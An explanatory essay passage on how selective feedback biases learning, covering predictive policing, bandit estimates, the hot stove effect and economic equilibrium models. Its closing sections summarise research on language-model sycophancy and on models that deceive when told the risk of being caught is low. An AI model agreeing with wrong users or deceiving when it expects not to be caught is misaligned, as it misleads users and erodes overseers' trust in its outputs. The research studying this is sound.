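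Isaac also compared arrests before and after police began using PredPol, using data from 2010 to 2018. In the parts of Southwest with the most recorded crime beforehand, arrest rates rose by 38% for Black residents and 45% for Latino residents but fell for white residents. A loop could produce this pattern, but so could other changes in policing over those years. If PredPol did not use arrests, as the company maintains, the extra arrests would not have affected its later predictions.

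### What patrols do to the records

Lum and Isaac had to calculate their own predictions, but The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) draws on more than 5.9 million that PredPol sent to police forces between 2018 and 2021. Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without any. This is direct evidence that coverage was very uneven, but a lasting difference in crime or in reporting would produce the same pattern as a patrol loop. Gizmodo's version of the article adds that the reporters could not establish whether officers went to the predicted areas or made arrests because of the predictions.

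The loop also depends on patrols adding records, and they do not always add many. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to four arrests, while serious violent crime in the targeted areas fell by 24% to 34%.

Jabri measured the effect on records most directly, in an American city of over a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the software's input, which changed the boxes it gave officers. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers were told to patrol with similar ones they were never shown.

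Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%, with no sign that it had moved to neighboring areas. Calls about gunfire roughly doubled, rising by about half a call per 1,000 boxes. Jabri suggests that residents may be more willing to call when police are nearby, or that officers heard the shots themselves. Because these calls were among the software's inputs, the increase is a field measurement of one link in the loop.

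But most of the serious crimes were also inputs, and they fell by far more than the gunfire calls rose. On balance, patrols probably lowered a box's predicted risk, making the software more likely to send officers elsewhere. The selected boxes did change often. Of the 1,924 boxes that appeared on the old list over about nine months, 83% were on it for 30 day shifts or fewer.

Jabri had no data on where officers went, and results from one city may not hold in others. Jabri also found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose in the patrolled boxes. The software in that city did not use traffic incidents to make its predictions. If a department's software did use them, recorded traffic incidents would rise wherever it sent patrols, so Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the types of crime used for prediction.

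## Does the error go away if the agent measures rates instead of counts?

Measuring rates fixes the mistake in the patrol urn but leaves another. An agent keeps trying an option it overrates, and the new results correct the estimate, but it stops trying an option it underrates, so that estimate stays wrong.

In the urn model with discovery rates of 11% in district A and 10% in B, the count-based rule ended up sending every patrol to A. If the dispatcher instead sends patrols in proportion to discoveries per visit, A's share settles at the correct 52.4%, as long as the officer keeps visiting both districts.

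But the officer may not keep visiting both districts. If the dispatcher starts with ten visits to each, there is a 35% chance that the officer finds no crime in B. B's estimated rate is then zero, and if the officer has found any crime in A, the dispatcher never sends anyone to B again.

### Abandoning the better option

A simple case shows how often this mistake can happen. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options. It knows that one always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, so it is better on average, but the agent doesn't know that. The agent starts with the unknown option and stays with it until that option's average payoff falls below 0.5. If that happens, the agent switches to the known option and never switches back, because it gets no new results from the unknown one.

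The average is at least 0.5 whenever the agent has had at least as many wins as losses. The lead of wins over losses is therefore a random walk that starts at zero, goes up by one with probability 0.6 and down by one with probability 0.4. The agent quits when the lead first reaches −1. Let *r* be the chance that the walk ever falls one step below its starting point. It can fall immediately, with probability 0.4. Or it can rise first, with probability 0.6, and then it has to fall two steps, each with chance *r*:

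*r* = 0.4 + 0.6*r*²

The solutions are *r* = 1 and *r* = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Because the walk drifts upwards, it has some chance of never falling below its start, so *r* = 2/3. In two runs out of three, the agent permanently abandons the better option, and from then on it loses 0.1 per choice on average.

Most of the damage happens early. In 40% of runs the agent quits after a single try, with an estimate of 0. In another 9.6% it quits after three tries with an estimate of 1/3, and in 4.6% after five tries with an estimate of 2/5. In general, it quits after exactly 2*k* + 1 tries with probability *C*_*k* × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(*k* + 1), where *C*_*k* is the number of possible orders of wins and losses (1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on, the Catalan numbers). Its estimate is then *k*/(2*k* + 1). Adding up all these cases gives an average estimate of 0.16 among the runs in which the agent quits. In the remaining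 third of runs the estimate converges to the true value, 0.6. Over all runs, the final estimate averages

2/3 × 0.16 + 1/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.31

which is about half of what the option really pays.

If the unknown option returned 1 with probability only 0.4, the same agent would be certain to quit it, after five tries on average. So the rule reliably corrects an overestimate of a bad option, but often makes an underestimate of a good one permanent.

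Looking back over the record doesn't help much. When the agent quits, its record contains exactly one more loss than wins. Such a record is 1.5 times as likely to come from the option that wins 40% of the time as from the one that wins 60% of the time, whether the agent quit after one try or 101, so a long record is no stronger evidence than a single loss.

### Why the averages come out too low

The low average in this example is a case of a general result. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that an option's average result underestimates its true mean, in expectation, if the rule for choosing options meets two conditions:

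- *Exploit.* Hold fixed the results of all other options and the number of times the agent has tried this one. If the agent would choose the option when its average is low, it would also choose it when its average is higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant options.* If the agent does not choose an option, that option's past results make no difference to which of the others it chooses.

The bias is zero only if the number of times the agent tries an option does not depend on that option's results. With two options, the Exploit condition is enough.

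Take the maintenance database, which answers 80% of questions, and web search, which answers 50%. Suppose the agent tries each source once and gives the third question to whichever did better, using the database if they tie. For two options with success rates μ₁ and μ₂, where ties go to the first, Nie and colleagues calculate the bias after three rounds exactly:

bias of option 1 = −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

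bias of option 2 = −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

With success rates of 0.8 and 0.5, the expected errors are −0.04 and −0.025, so the agent's expected averages are 76% for the database and 47.5% for web search. Both are too low, although the agent has calculated each average correctly. If the first database query succeeds, the agent queries the database again, and the second result tends to lower the average from 100%. If that first query fails and web search succeeds, the database's average stays at 0%.

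Greedy rules meet both conditions, and so do several rules that explore more. An *epsilon-greedy* rule usually picks the option with the best average but occasionally picks one at random. An *upper-confidence* rule adds a bonus to each option's average, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that option more often. *Thompson sampling* draws a plausible value for each option from the agent's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Nie and colleagues extend their result to Thompson sampling when better results from an option make higher draws for it more likely.

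They also simulated all four rules 10,000 times with five options. The options' true means ran from 0.25 to 1, and their results had a standard deviation of 1. After 100 steps, at least three of the five options looked worse than they were in 59% of runs with epsilon-greedy, 66% with greedy, 67% with Thompson sampling and 74% with an upper-confidence rule called lil'UCB. The figure would have been 50% if each option had been equally likely to look better or worse than it was, independently of the others.

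The rules differ more later in a run. In another simulation, with three options, the bias in the best option's average soon faded under lil'UCB but levelled off under the greedy rule. Some of the greedy runs got stuck on a worse option, which can happen only if the best option's average is too low. With two options, the greedy rule's bias was still about −0.2 after 1,000 steps. Under epsilon-greedy, the biases had practically gone by then, because occasional random choices keep producing new results for every option.

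### Stopping and reporting can push the estimate up

Nie and colleagues' theorem concerns an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. In practice, people and agents often look at the results before deciding when to stop and which option to report. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, therefore call Nie and colleagues' title misleading for practitioners, who might conclude from it that an agent's figures are always too low.

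Shin and colleagues separate three ways in which results can influence an estimate. They call a sampling rule "optimistic" if a higher result from an option makes the agent try that option more, a stopping rule optimistic if a higher result ends the experiment sooner, and a rule for choosing what to report optimistic if a higher result makes the agent more likely to report that option. On its own, optimistic sampling biases the average downwards, while optimistic stopping and optimistic choosing each bias it upwards.

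A short formula explains the signs for sampling and stopping. Let *N* be the number of times the agent tries an option, *M* the average result and μ the true mean. Each try adds μ to the total on average, so the expected total, E[*MN*], equals μE[*N*]. But E[*MN*] also equals E[*M*]E[*N*] plus the covariance of *M* and *N*, which is positive if high averages tend to go with many tries. Rearranging gives

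E[*M*] − μ = −Cov(*M*, *N*) / E[*N*]

In the three-round example, the database's average tends to be higher in the runs where the agent queries it twice. The covariance is 0.076 and the expected number of queries is 1.9, which gives the bias of −0.04 again.

The rule for when to stop testing can bias a measured rate. Suppose many people each test web search until it first succeeds, then report its success rate. If the true rate is 50%, half of them stop after one query and report 100%, a quarter stop after two and report 50%, and an eighth stop after three and report 33%. The reports average 69%. High averages go with few tries here, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. The direction of the bias depends on whether good or bad results end the test. An agent that stops trying an option after bad results, like the one that quit below 0.5, gets an average that is too low.

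Suppose a tester has two sources that each work half the time, tries each once, and reports the better result. At least one source works in three cases out of four, so the reported rate averages 75%. The number of tries is fixed and neither source's own average is biased, so the error comes entirely from the tester choosing which result to report.

For the option that pays 0.6, the direction of the error depends on which agents are included. After three rounds, about half of the agents are still using it, and their estimates average 0.81, which is much too high. The agents that have quit have estimates averaging 0.06, so the average over all agents is 0.44, which is too low.

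When sampling, stopping and choosing all depend on the results, the net bias can go either way. Shin and colleagues prove that when an agent uses lil'UCB to find the best option, the average it reports for the option it picks is always too high in expectation. The agent stops once its tries of one option reach a set multiple of its tries of all the others combined, and it picks that option. In the paper's simulations with three options, the overestimate was larger when the options were further apart, because the agent then needed fewer tries before stopping.

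The same thing probably happens when a research agent tries several methods, gives up on those that start badly and stops when one works. It is likely to overestimate how well the winning method works and underestimate the abandoned ones, so the gap between them looks bigger than it is.

### The hot stove effect in people

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, gave this asymmetry the name it has in psychology and management research, the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid and may never go near another one, hot or cold, an image that *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* also uses. Denrell and March used the effect to suggest that learning could also explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change, which researchers usually attribute to character or culture.

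Denrell's later calculation considers a learner who samples an option more after a good start. If the option's true mean is zero and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the learner's average estimate is −0.141. If the standard deviation is 5, the average estimate falls to −0.705. The more variable option looks worse, so even a learner with no dislike of risk will tend to avoid it.

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested how people learn when they get feedback only on what they try. They had 88 students play a computer game with beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, eating a bad one took 10 away, and players earned up to $5 depending on their remaining energy. Each of 36 beans came up three times, and players learned a bean's value only if they ate it. Afterwards they classified the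 beans as good or bad without feedback. They got 77% of the bad beans right but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would have given 50%. Players who wrongly believed a bean was good would eat it and discover the mistake, but those who wrongly believed a bean was bad would avoid it and not find out. In a follow-up experiment, players saw the value of every bean whether or not they ate it, and the difference in accuracy disappeared.

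Each bean always had the same value, so bad luck with a particular bean cannot explain the false beliefs. Players had to generalise from one bean to similar ones. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, studied this more closely with 101 people who played beekeepers. There were 16 kinds of bee, which differed in four features such as wings and stripes. Only the quarter with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned two cents, and trying a dangerous one cost ten. One group learned about a hive only by trying to harvest it, while the other also saw what would have happened at the hives they avoided.

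In a final test without feedback, the group with limited feedback made the right choice 71.5% of the time, against 81.5% for the group with full feedback. Many in the limited-feedback group seem to have noticed one of the two features and avoided every bee that had it. That rule kept them safe from dangerous bees, but also away from the friendly bees that would have shown the rule was too broad.

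The main problem was probably how the feedback was selected, rather than the reduced amount of it. Rich and Gureckis ran a learning model that received feedback only on the options it approached, and the model fell into the same trap. When they gave it the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen options, it did not.

Such traps can be hard to escape. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, tried several changes designed to prevent this one, but people still fell into it. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, let trapped learners watch a partner use the best rule, but only a minority escaped.

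The evidence is weaker for the simplest version of the effect, in which someone has bad luck with one option and then avoids it. Rich and Gureckis note that researchers have found this surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested a related case with two bags that held the same mix of coloured balls. Participants first saw 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, which led them to think the bags differed. They then made 84 choices of their own.

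When the bad colour lost participants points and came up a quarter of the time, they initially believed the bags differed by 8.6 percentage points and still believed they differed by 7 at the end. When it came up three quarters of the time, they switched between bags more and the false belief faded to a difference of about 1 percentage point. In a separate experiment where people could only win points, the final believed difference was 4 percentage points when wins were common, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that avoiding losses keeps false beliefs alive more than pursuing gains does. But given how much the answers varied, chance could explain the gap between 7 and 4 percentage points in the two experiments.

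People are also slow to return to an option for reasons other than missing feedback. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who saw the results of both options still adapted more slowly when an option was improving than when one was getting worse. In the second part of the task, they picked the better option 52% of the time with an improving option and 64% with a worsening one. For participants who saw only the results of their own choices, the figures were 44% and 67%, a gap about twice as large.

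### A biased estimate is not the same as a wrong decision

An agent can have biased estimates and still choose well. An agent using lil'UCB can underestimate the worse options for a long time, but this does little harm because it has no reason to choose them. Participants in Vanlooy and colleagues' study ended up with a false belief, but they lost nothing by favouring one bag because both bags paid the same.

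An agent can also have an unbiased estimate and still make a lasting mistake. Suppose it makes exactly one try of the option that pays 0.6, then commits permanently to that option if it won or to the known 0.5 if it lost. Its estimate is unbiased because the number of tries does not depend on the result, but it abandons the better option in 40% of runs.

That is lower than the two-thirds failure rate of the agent that kept checking its average. The checking agent can drop the option at any point but can never take it up again, so every extra check is another chance to drop a good option by mistake. However, it is also certain to drop an option whose average payoff is only 0.4, which the agent that commits after one try would keep 40% of the time.

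Statisticians who know the agent's sampling rule can sometimes correct its estimates afterwards, but the agent has already spent its time on the worse option. It will keep doing so unless the corrected estimates change what it does next.

Better reasoning from the same data does not solve the problem either. Denrell proves that if Bayesian learners start with correct odds for each possibility and update them by the rules of probability, their beliefs average out to the mean they started with, even if they sample more after good results. But when payoffs and starting beliefs follow normal distributions, most of these learners end up below that mean.

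The two-option example shows the same pattern. Suppose half of all unknown options pay 1 with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.4, and the agent knows this. It starts with an expected payoff of 0.5 and keeps trying the unknown option while its expected payoff is at least 0.5, which leads to the same choices as before. When an agent quits, the odds given its record are 3 to 2 that its option is the worse kind, so it correctly puts the expected payoff at 0.48. Five agents in six quit with this estimate, and the sixth goes on to learn that its option pays 0.6 on average. The agents' estimates average exactly 0.5, yet two thirds of those that had the better option have abandoned it, each because of an expected shortfall of 0.02 per try.

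## Would a rational agent that values information discover its mistake?

A rational agent that values information doesn't always discover its mistake. It experiments more than a greedy agent and makes fewer lasting mistakes, but it stops when it expects to give up more reward by experimenting again than it would gain from what it learns. If its belief is wrong at that point, it can stay wrong permanently, even though more data of a different kind would correct it. Economists call this *incomplete learning*.

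### A seller who stops experimenting

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can find out only by charging different prices. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) cites this work as part of a literature in which agents can do best by settling for a wrong belief, because experiments are costly.

An example shows how much patience helps. A seller can charge 50 cents, and every customer will buy, or $1, and either 60% or 40% will. The seller thinks the two rates equally likely. These are the same odds as in the earlier choice between a known and an unknown option, but that agent considered only its next payoff, while this seller also cares about later customers. Its *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of a dollar earned from the next customer. With δ = 0, only the current customer matters, and as δ approaches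 1, all future customers matter almost equally.

The seller's odds depend only on how many more customers have refused $1 than accepted it. Its best plan is to charge $1 until refusals lead by some number *k*, then go back to 50 cents for good. To find *k*, let *T* be the number of customers it takes for refusals to lead by one. Let *g* be the average of δ^*T* if 60% of customers buy, and *h* the same average if 40% buy. Then

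*g* = δ(0.4 + 0.6*g*²) and *h* = δ(0.6 + 0.4*h*²)

Charging $1 earns 10 cents more per customer than the safe price in the first case and 10 cents less in the second. The expected gain from the plan is therefore

0.05 × (*h*^*k* − *g*^*k*) / (1 − δ)

The best *k* is the one that makes this largest. If $1 really is the better price, the chance that refusals ever lead by *k* is (2/3)^*k*.

| Discount factor | Lead of refusals at which the seller gives up | Chance of abandoning $1 when it is the better price |
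|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1% |

Patience makes the mistake much rarer but never rules it out, because any seller with a discount factor below 1 gives up on the $1 price after enough refusals. The seller has not miscalculated, since by the time one with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up, the odds are about 11 to 1 that $1 is the worse price.

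### Beliefs that fit everything the agent sees

The seller who has gone back to 50 cents is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987 under another name, and Fudenberg and Levine introduced it independently in 1993. They were studying games, but the definition is simpler for a single agent. Let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the true probability of outcome *y* after action *x*, and let *Q̂*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the agent believes. An action *x*\* and a belief *Q̂* form a self-confirming equilibrium if

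- *x*\* has the highest expected payoff according to *Q̂*, and
- *Q̂*(*y* | *x*\*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*\*) for every outcome *y*.

The second condition covers only the action the agent takes, so the belief can be wrong about every other action. The better-known Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about those actions too.

This definition assumes that the agent's belief can match what it sees. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk–Nash equilibrium* also covers agents whose possible explanations are all wrong. Suppose that the agent considers a set of models *Q*_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The misfit between a model and the data that action *x* produces is

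*K*(*x*, θ) = E[ln(*Q*(*Y* | *x*) / *Q*_θ(*Y* | *x*))]

where the average is over outcomes *Y* that really follow *x*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model predicts those outcomes perfectly and positive otherwise. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent believes only in models with the smallest misfit at *x*\*, and *x*\* is the best action given that belief.

If the true model is among those the agent considers, the smallest misfit is zero, so every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They do not prove the converse, that for each such equilibrium some starting belief can lead the agent there.

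### The advertising example

A firm chooses an amount of advertising *x* and sees sales of

*y* = α + β*x* + noise

where α is what it would sell without advertising, β is the return on advertising, and the noise averages zero. Advertising costs *x*²/2. If the firm believes that the intercept is *a* and the slope is *b*, it expects a profit of *a* + *bx* − *x*²/2, which is highest at *x* = *b*. So the best action equals the slope that the firm believes in.

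Suppose that the true intercept is 0 and the true slope is 2. The firm should choose *x* = 2, which brings average sales of 4 at a cost of 2, for a profit of 2. But it believes that both the intercept and the slope are 1, so it chooses *x* = 1 and expects sales of 1 + 1 = 2. Actual sales average 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, as expected, and the firm earns 1.5. It thinks that *x* = 2 would bring sales of 3 and a profit of only 1, so it sees no reason to try it. The firm credits its baseline with sales that the advertising produced, and nothing it sees contradicts this.

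There are many such resting points. Any belief with *a* = α + β*b* − *b*² (here, *a* = 2*b* − *b*²) correctly predicts average sales at the action that is optimal under that belief. Taking that action loses (2 − *b*)²/2 per period compared with the truly optimal action.

A firm certain of its belief would stay at such a point forever, but an uncertain firm would adjust its estimates, and therefore its advertising, as results came in. Many results at each of two different amounts of advertising are enough to work out both the intercept and the slope, so one might expect these small changes to lead the firm to the truth.

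### Why small adjustments teach so little

Usually they do not, as Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*. Their agent starts with a normal distribution over possible intercepts and slopes, rules nothing out, and updates by Bayes' rule. Let *V* be the precision of its belief about the slope, meaning 1 divided by the variance, and let *x̄* be the average of its past actions. After a new action *x*,

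new *V* = old *V* + *A*/(*A* + 1) × (*x* − *x̄*)²

where *A* is the number of observations so far. Both *A* and *x̄* count the starting belief as if it were some earlier data. If the firm repeats its average action, *V* does not change. It learns more about sales at that amount of advertising and nothing about the slope.

So everything depends on the gap *D* = *x* − *x̄*. A firm that ignores the value of information sets *x* equal to its slope estimate, and its action moves only when the estimate does. A chance rise or fall in sales of size ε moves the estimate by about *D*ε/*V*. Once the firm has many observations, *x̄* barely moves, so the next gap is about

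(1 + ε/*V*) × *D*

Each period multiplies the gap by a random factor that averages 1. This tends to shrink the gap over time, just as a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 and *V* stayed at 4, the gap would typically halve about every 20 periods. A smaller gap yields less information, so the estimate moves less, which changes the next action less.

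The shrinking slows as *V* grows, but Kaji and colleagues prove that *V* still stops at a finite value. The slope estimate settles on a wrong number with probability one for almost every true intercept and slope that meets their conditions.

Kaji and colleagues also simulated 2,000 advertisers who started with the same belief, centred on the true values, and differed only in the random noise in their sales. After 5,000 periods their estimates had practically stopped moving, and 56% of them overestimated their baseline sales while 44% underestimated them. Kaji and colleagues call the first group overconfident and the second underconfident.

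The result depends on the agent reacting to its slope estimate. Suppose a firm instead aims for a fixed sales target. If it revises its intercept and slope without changing its predicted sales, it has no reason to change its advertising, and the random multiplication never starts. In an example of this kind, Kaji and colleagues prove that an agent whose starting belief is concentrated near the truth almost certainly learns the truth. Its adjustments also die out, but slowly enough that *V* keeps growing.

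### What if the firm values information?

In Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, the agent plans ahead and experiments whenever the information is worthwhile. It still fails to learn the true slope, however patient it is, as long as its discount factor is below 1.

The advertising example shows why. Suppose that the firm has settled at *x* = *b* and knows average sales there very well. Moving its advertising by a small amount *d* for one period costs *d*²/2 in expected profit. The benefit comes from knowing the slope better. With precision *V*, the firm expects to lose 1/(2*V*) per period from not knowing the true slope, and the experiment raises *V* by about *d*², which cuts that loss by about *d*²/(2*V*²) in every later period. Adding up the later periods with discounting, the direct benefit divided by the cost is

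δ / ((1 − δ)*V*²)

For a firm with a discount factor of 0.99, this ratio is about 6 when *V* = 4, so experimenting pays. When *V* = 30, it is about 0.11, so each dollar spent on an experiment returns about 11 cents. A smaller experiment would not help, because *d* cancels out of the ratio.

The difficult part of the proof is that an optimal plan could in principle jump about in ways that keep generating information. Kaji and colleagues show that once beliefs are precise enough, the best action stays so close to a smooth rule that the gap keeps shrinking as before. The conclusion holds for every optimal policy, including ones that randomise between equally good actions, under these conditions:

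- Outcomes depend on the action through a straight line with a fixed intercept and slope plus normal noise, and the agent knows this.
- The agent chooses from a bounded range of actions, and its payoff varies smoothly with the action.
- It learns only from the results of its own actions. Outside data could change the conclusion.
- An agent that knew the true line would have a single best action. If that action lies inside the range, the payoff must curve downwards there and must depend on the average outcome. If it lies at an endpoint, the payoff must still be rising towards that endpoint.

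In the advertising example, the last condition fails only if the true slope exactly equals an endpoint of the range. The firm can work this out in advance, so it follows its best plan knowing that the plan will leave it with a wrong slope.

### How wrong does the firm end up?

In this theorem, "wrong" means not exactly right, so the error may be tiny. The firm's final belief is still a normal distribution with variance 1/*V*, so it does not become certain of a false slope. If *V* stops at 30, the firm's estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and it expects to lose about 0.017 per period, compared with a best possible profit of 2 in the example. A patient firm that starts with a reasonable belief can lose almost nothing even if it never learns the exact slope.

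Kaji and colleagues prove a separate theorem that covers large mistakes, such as believing a slope is 1 when it is 2. A forward-looking agent stays near a wrong resting point with probability close to one if its starting belief is precise enough and close enough to that point. With *V* = 30, a true slope of 2 is about 5.5 standard deviations from an estimate of 1, so the firm starts out almost sure that the slope is not 2, though it has not ruled it out. Large lasting errors therefore require an overconfident starting belief as well as a lack of experiments.

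Their simulations of forward-looking firms fall between these cases. The true slope was 1, and one group of firms started with an estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After 1,000 periods the group's median estimate was 0.53. A firm that acts on that estimate loses about 0.11 per period out of a possible 1.5. These firms were very impatient, though. Their discount factor was 0.6, so they valued profit ten periods ahead at less than 1% of profit today.

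### The contrast with Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is guaranteed to perform well in the long run on many bandit problems. This seems to conflict with the claim that the best policy does not learn.

In the advertising example, a firm using it would draw a slope at random from its belief each period and advertise as if that slope were correct. The draws would have a variance of 1/*V* around its estimate, so each period would add roughly 1/*V* to the precision *V*. Over *t* periods, *V* would grow roughly like the square root of 2*t*, reaching about 100 after 5,000 periods. The firm's total loss by then, compared with a firm that knew the slope all along, would be about 100, or 0.02 per period. The precision would grow without limit, and the average loss would fall towards zero.

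So the firm would learn the true slope, at no long-run average cost. Kaji and colleagues prove that any policy which learns the truth and settles on the best action is optimal for an infinitely patient agent, but that if the discount factor is below 1, no policy with a positive chance of learning the truth can be optimal under their conditions. The guarantees for Thompson sampling concern long-run averages, which do not depend on when a loss occurs. An agent that discounts the future does care when losses occur, and for it the losses from continued experiments eventually outweigh the benefits.

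### When all the agent's explanations are wrong

Kaji and colleagues compare their model with a 2018 model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack in which the decision maker, unlike the agents discussed so far, does not consider the truth possible. It is unshakably overconfident about its own ability, which corresponds to the intercept. It learns only about the slope, and its belief settles on a wrong value.

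In the advertising example, suppose a firm is certain that its baseline is 0.75 when it is really 0. The firm starts with the correct slope of 2 and re-estimates it after a long run of results at each amount of advertising. At *x* = 2 it sees average sales of 4, attributes 0.75 of that to its baseline, and concludes that the slope is 3.25/2 = 1.625. It cuts its advertising to 1.625, sees average sales of 3.25, and lowers its estimate to about 1.54. The estimate eventually settles at the wrong value of 1.5, where the firm expects average sales of 3 and gets them.

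The firm could find the mistake in its own records. Sales fell by 0.75 when advertising fell by 0.375, which gives a slope of 2. But the firm never asks whether its baseline is wrong. More exploration would not help much. If the firm split its time equally between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3, the slope that best fitted the results would be 1.7.

An agent with a wrong model can also reach a wrong conclusion while regularly trying every option. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who praises or criticises students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are unrelated, so students who did badly tend to improve and students who did well tend to get worse. The instructor does not account for this and attributes the changes to what she said. Because she mostly criticises weak performances and praises strong ones, she concludes that criticism works and praise does harm.

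She criticises even some above-average students, although the model penalises her for saying something untrue. If the penalty is twice the size of the untruth, she criticises about 81% of students. She has plenty of data on both responses, but the way she chooses between them misleads her. If she tossed a coin instead, neither group would change on average, and she would correctly conclude that her words had no effect.

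### An agent that expects ruin

An agent can also consider the truth possible but never test it because it expects the test to end badly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected future reward. The paper shows that a badly chosen starting belief, or *prior*, can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy.

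The *dogmatic prior* combines an agent's ordinary beliefs with belief in a trap world, which can be constructed for any policy that a computer could carry out. The trap world looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but after the first departure every reward is 0, the lowest possible on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior weights the trap world and the ordinary beliefs in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. As long as the agent follows the policy, both predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio.

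The agent then values any departure from its policy at no more than ε/(1 + ε), because it expects a reward only if the trap is not real. With ε = 0.01, it is 99% sure the trap is real, so it will stick with a policy that it expects to earn 0.02 per step, even if another action would really earn 1. It might leave only if it expected the policy to earn 0.01 or less, since it would then have little to lose.

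Patience saved most of the sellers in the pricing example, but it does not help here, because AIXI expects the ruin to last forever. The theorem holds for any discounting that gives the future a finite total weight.

Leike and Hutter designed this prior to cause trouble, so it doesn't show how a typical agent behaves. But it does show that an agent can reason ideally, be willing to consider every possibility, and still not test its beliefs. In a less extreme case, the note in the maintenance-database example might say that a query could shut down the factory. An agent that valued information would still leave the database alone, and it would be right to do so if the note were true.

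### Does the theory explain sycophancy?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk–Nash theory to language models. Its main example is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

In their model an agent either agrees with the user or gives an honest correction. Raters approve of agreement with probability *p*_S and of honesty with probability *p*_H. The agent does not estimate these rates separately. It believes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot imagine a world in which raters usually approve of both. If it agrees in a share *s* of cases, the value of θ that best fits its data is

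θ = *s* × *p*_S + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*_H)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose that raters approve of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees finds θ = 0.6, concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. If it explored by being honest in 10% of cases, θ would be 0.55, and it would still prefer to agree. Its preference would change only if it were honest in more than 20% of cases. An agent that explored but kept separate records for agreement and honesty would soon notice that raters approve of honesty 90% of the time.

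For this agent, Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting behaviour exactly when *p*_H is above 0.5 and *p*_S is below it. If both are above 0.5, the agent can settle on either response, and if both are below 0.5, it can switch back and forth. They contrast it with an agent that already knows both approval rates and picks the response with the higher one. An agent that had to learn the rates could also get stuck always agreeing. An agent can therefore get stuck without the single-parameter model, but the model explains why some exploration might fail to free it.

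Xu and colleagues assume, but do not show, that real language models treat agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale. Their result on *hallucination*, the confident statement of falsehoods, rests on the same assumption, since it is the same theorem with the two responses relabelled. They call such failures "structural necessities", but the theorem applies only to agents with this flaw.

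They also tested six language models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model answered users who had made factual errors 50 times in a row and could see its ten most recent results. It received approval at random, at rates the researchers set. The models were mostly honest where the theory predicted honesty, varied widely between runs when both approval rates were high, and switched most often when both were low.

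These patterns fit the theory, but they would also fit the much simpler rule of repeating a response that won approval and switching after one that did not. The short memory could itself trap a model, because after ten agreements in a row its memory would no longer contain any result of being honest. The tests did not change the models' weights, so they show how models react to recent feedback in a conversation, not how training on human approval affects them.

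A second theorem concerns deception. An agent can be honest and earn 10, or it can deceive and earn 100 if it succeeds but lose 100 if it gets caught. Deception has the higher expected reward only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent considers only chances within a fixed range. If the whole range lies below 45%, the agent deceives forever, however often it gets caught. If the range is 0% to 10% and the true chance is 90%, the agent expects to earn 80 each time but loses 80 on average. If the whole range lies above 45%, the agent is always honest.

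The same six models behaved much like this, but only after researchers gave them an optimistic or pessimistic view of the risk in the system prompt. The test shows that models can hold on to an instructed belief through 50 rounds of feedback, but not that training gives them beliefs with such rigid limits. Pessimism kept the models honest almost all the time, even when the true chance of getting caught was zero. Because they so rarely tried to deceive, they had almost no chance to discover that their belief was false.

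## Do language-model agents look for evidence against what they believe?

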